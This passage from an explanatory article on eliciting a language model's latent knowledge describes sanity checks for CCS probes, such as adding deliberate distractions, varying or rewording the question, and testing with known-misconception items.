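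Agreement between repeated runs is also weak evidence that the labels are right, because every run can settle on the same salient feature. Disagreement is more informative. In the experiment with "Banana" and "Shed", CCS probes that differed only in their starting points learned different features, so a user would have seen that something was wrong. When Alice's opinion was in the prompt, the probes no longer split into two groups this way, and a user who relied on repeated runs could have missed the problem.

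### Checks that need few or no correct labels

Farquhar and colleagues suggest sanity-checking new methods with prompts like theirs, to which a distraction has been added on purpose. The check doesn't require knowing the right answers. If a user adds a professor's opinion at random and the labels match it 50% of the time, the opinion has had no visible effect. If they match it 80% of the time, the method is easy to mislead. The check covers only distractions the user thinks of, and those already in the data may be different.

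The tests on LIAR suggest another check, which is whether the labels change when the question does. A user could run the method once for factual accuracy and once for political leaning. If the two sets are nearly the same and there is no reason for the properties to be correlated, at least one set is wrong. The user could also compare the labels with simple properties such as length, tone or author.

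Rewording the question is also useful. Farquhar and colleagues found that probes on TruthfulQA were more accurate when the prompt told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. If labels change a lot between reasonable wordings, the user knows that the wording matters, but not which wording is right.

Burns credits Beth Barnes with a way to tell a superhuman model's beliefs from its predictions of what humans would say. People should be unsure about questions that no person can answer, so a prediction of their opinion should be close to 50/50, while the model's own belief should be confident. The political statements are a reason for caution about this test, because several methods gave confident answers to them even though there was nothing to know. People are also often confident about things they don't know, so an accurate prediction of their answers would be confident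 too.

A user who can get a small number of correct labels should use them on questions where the truth differs from what the method might be following instead, such as popular or expert belief. A hundred ordinary questions might contain only five on which popular belief is wrong, so a method that followed popular belief would still score 95%. Twenty questions about known misconceptions would reveal the problem. To test for expert belief, the user could use recent results that surprised specialists, as long as they were not in the model's training data, or ask for forecasts and wait for the outcomes. Such questions may still differ from the ones the user cares about, so a method that does well on the test can still fail on those.
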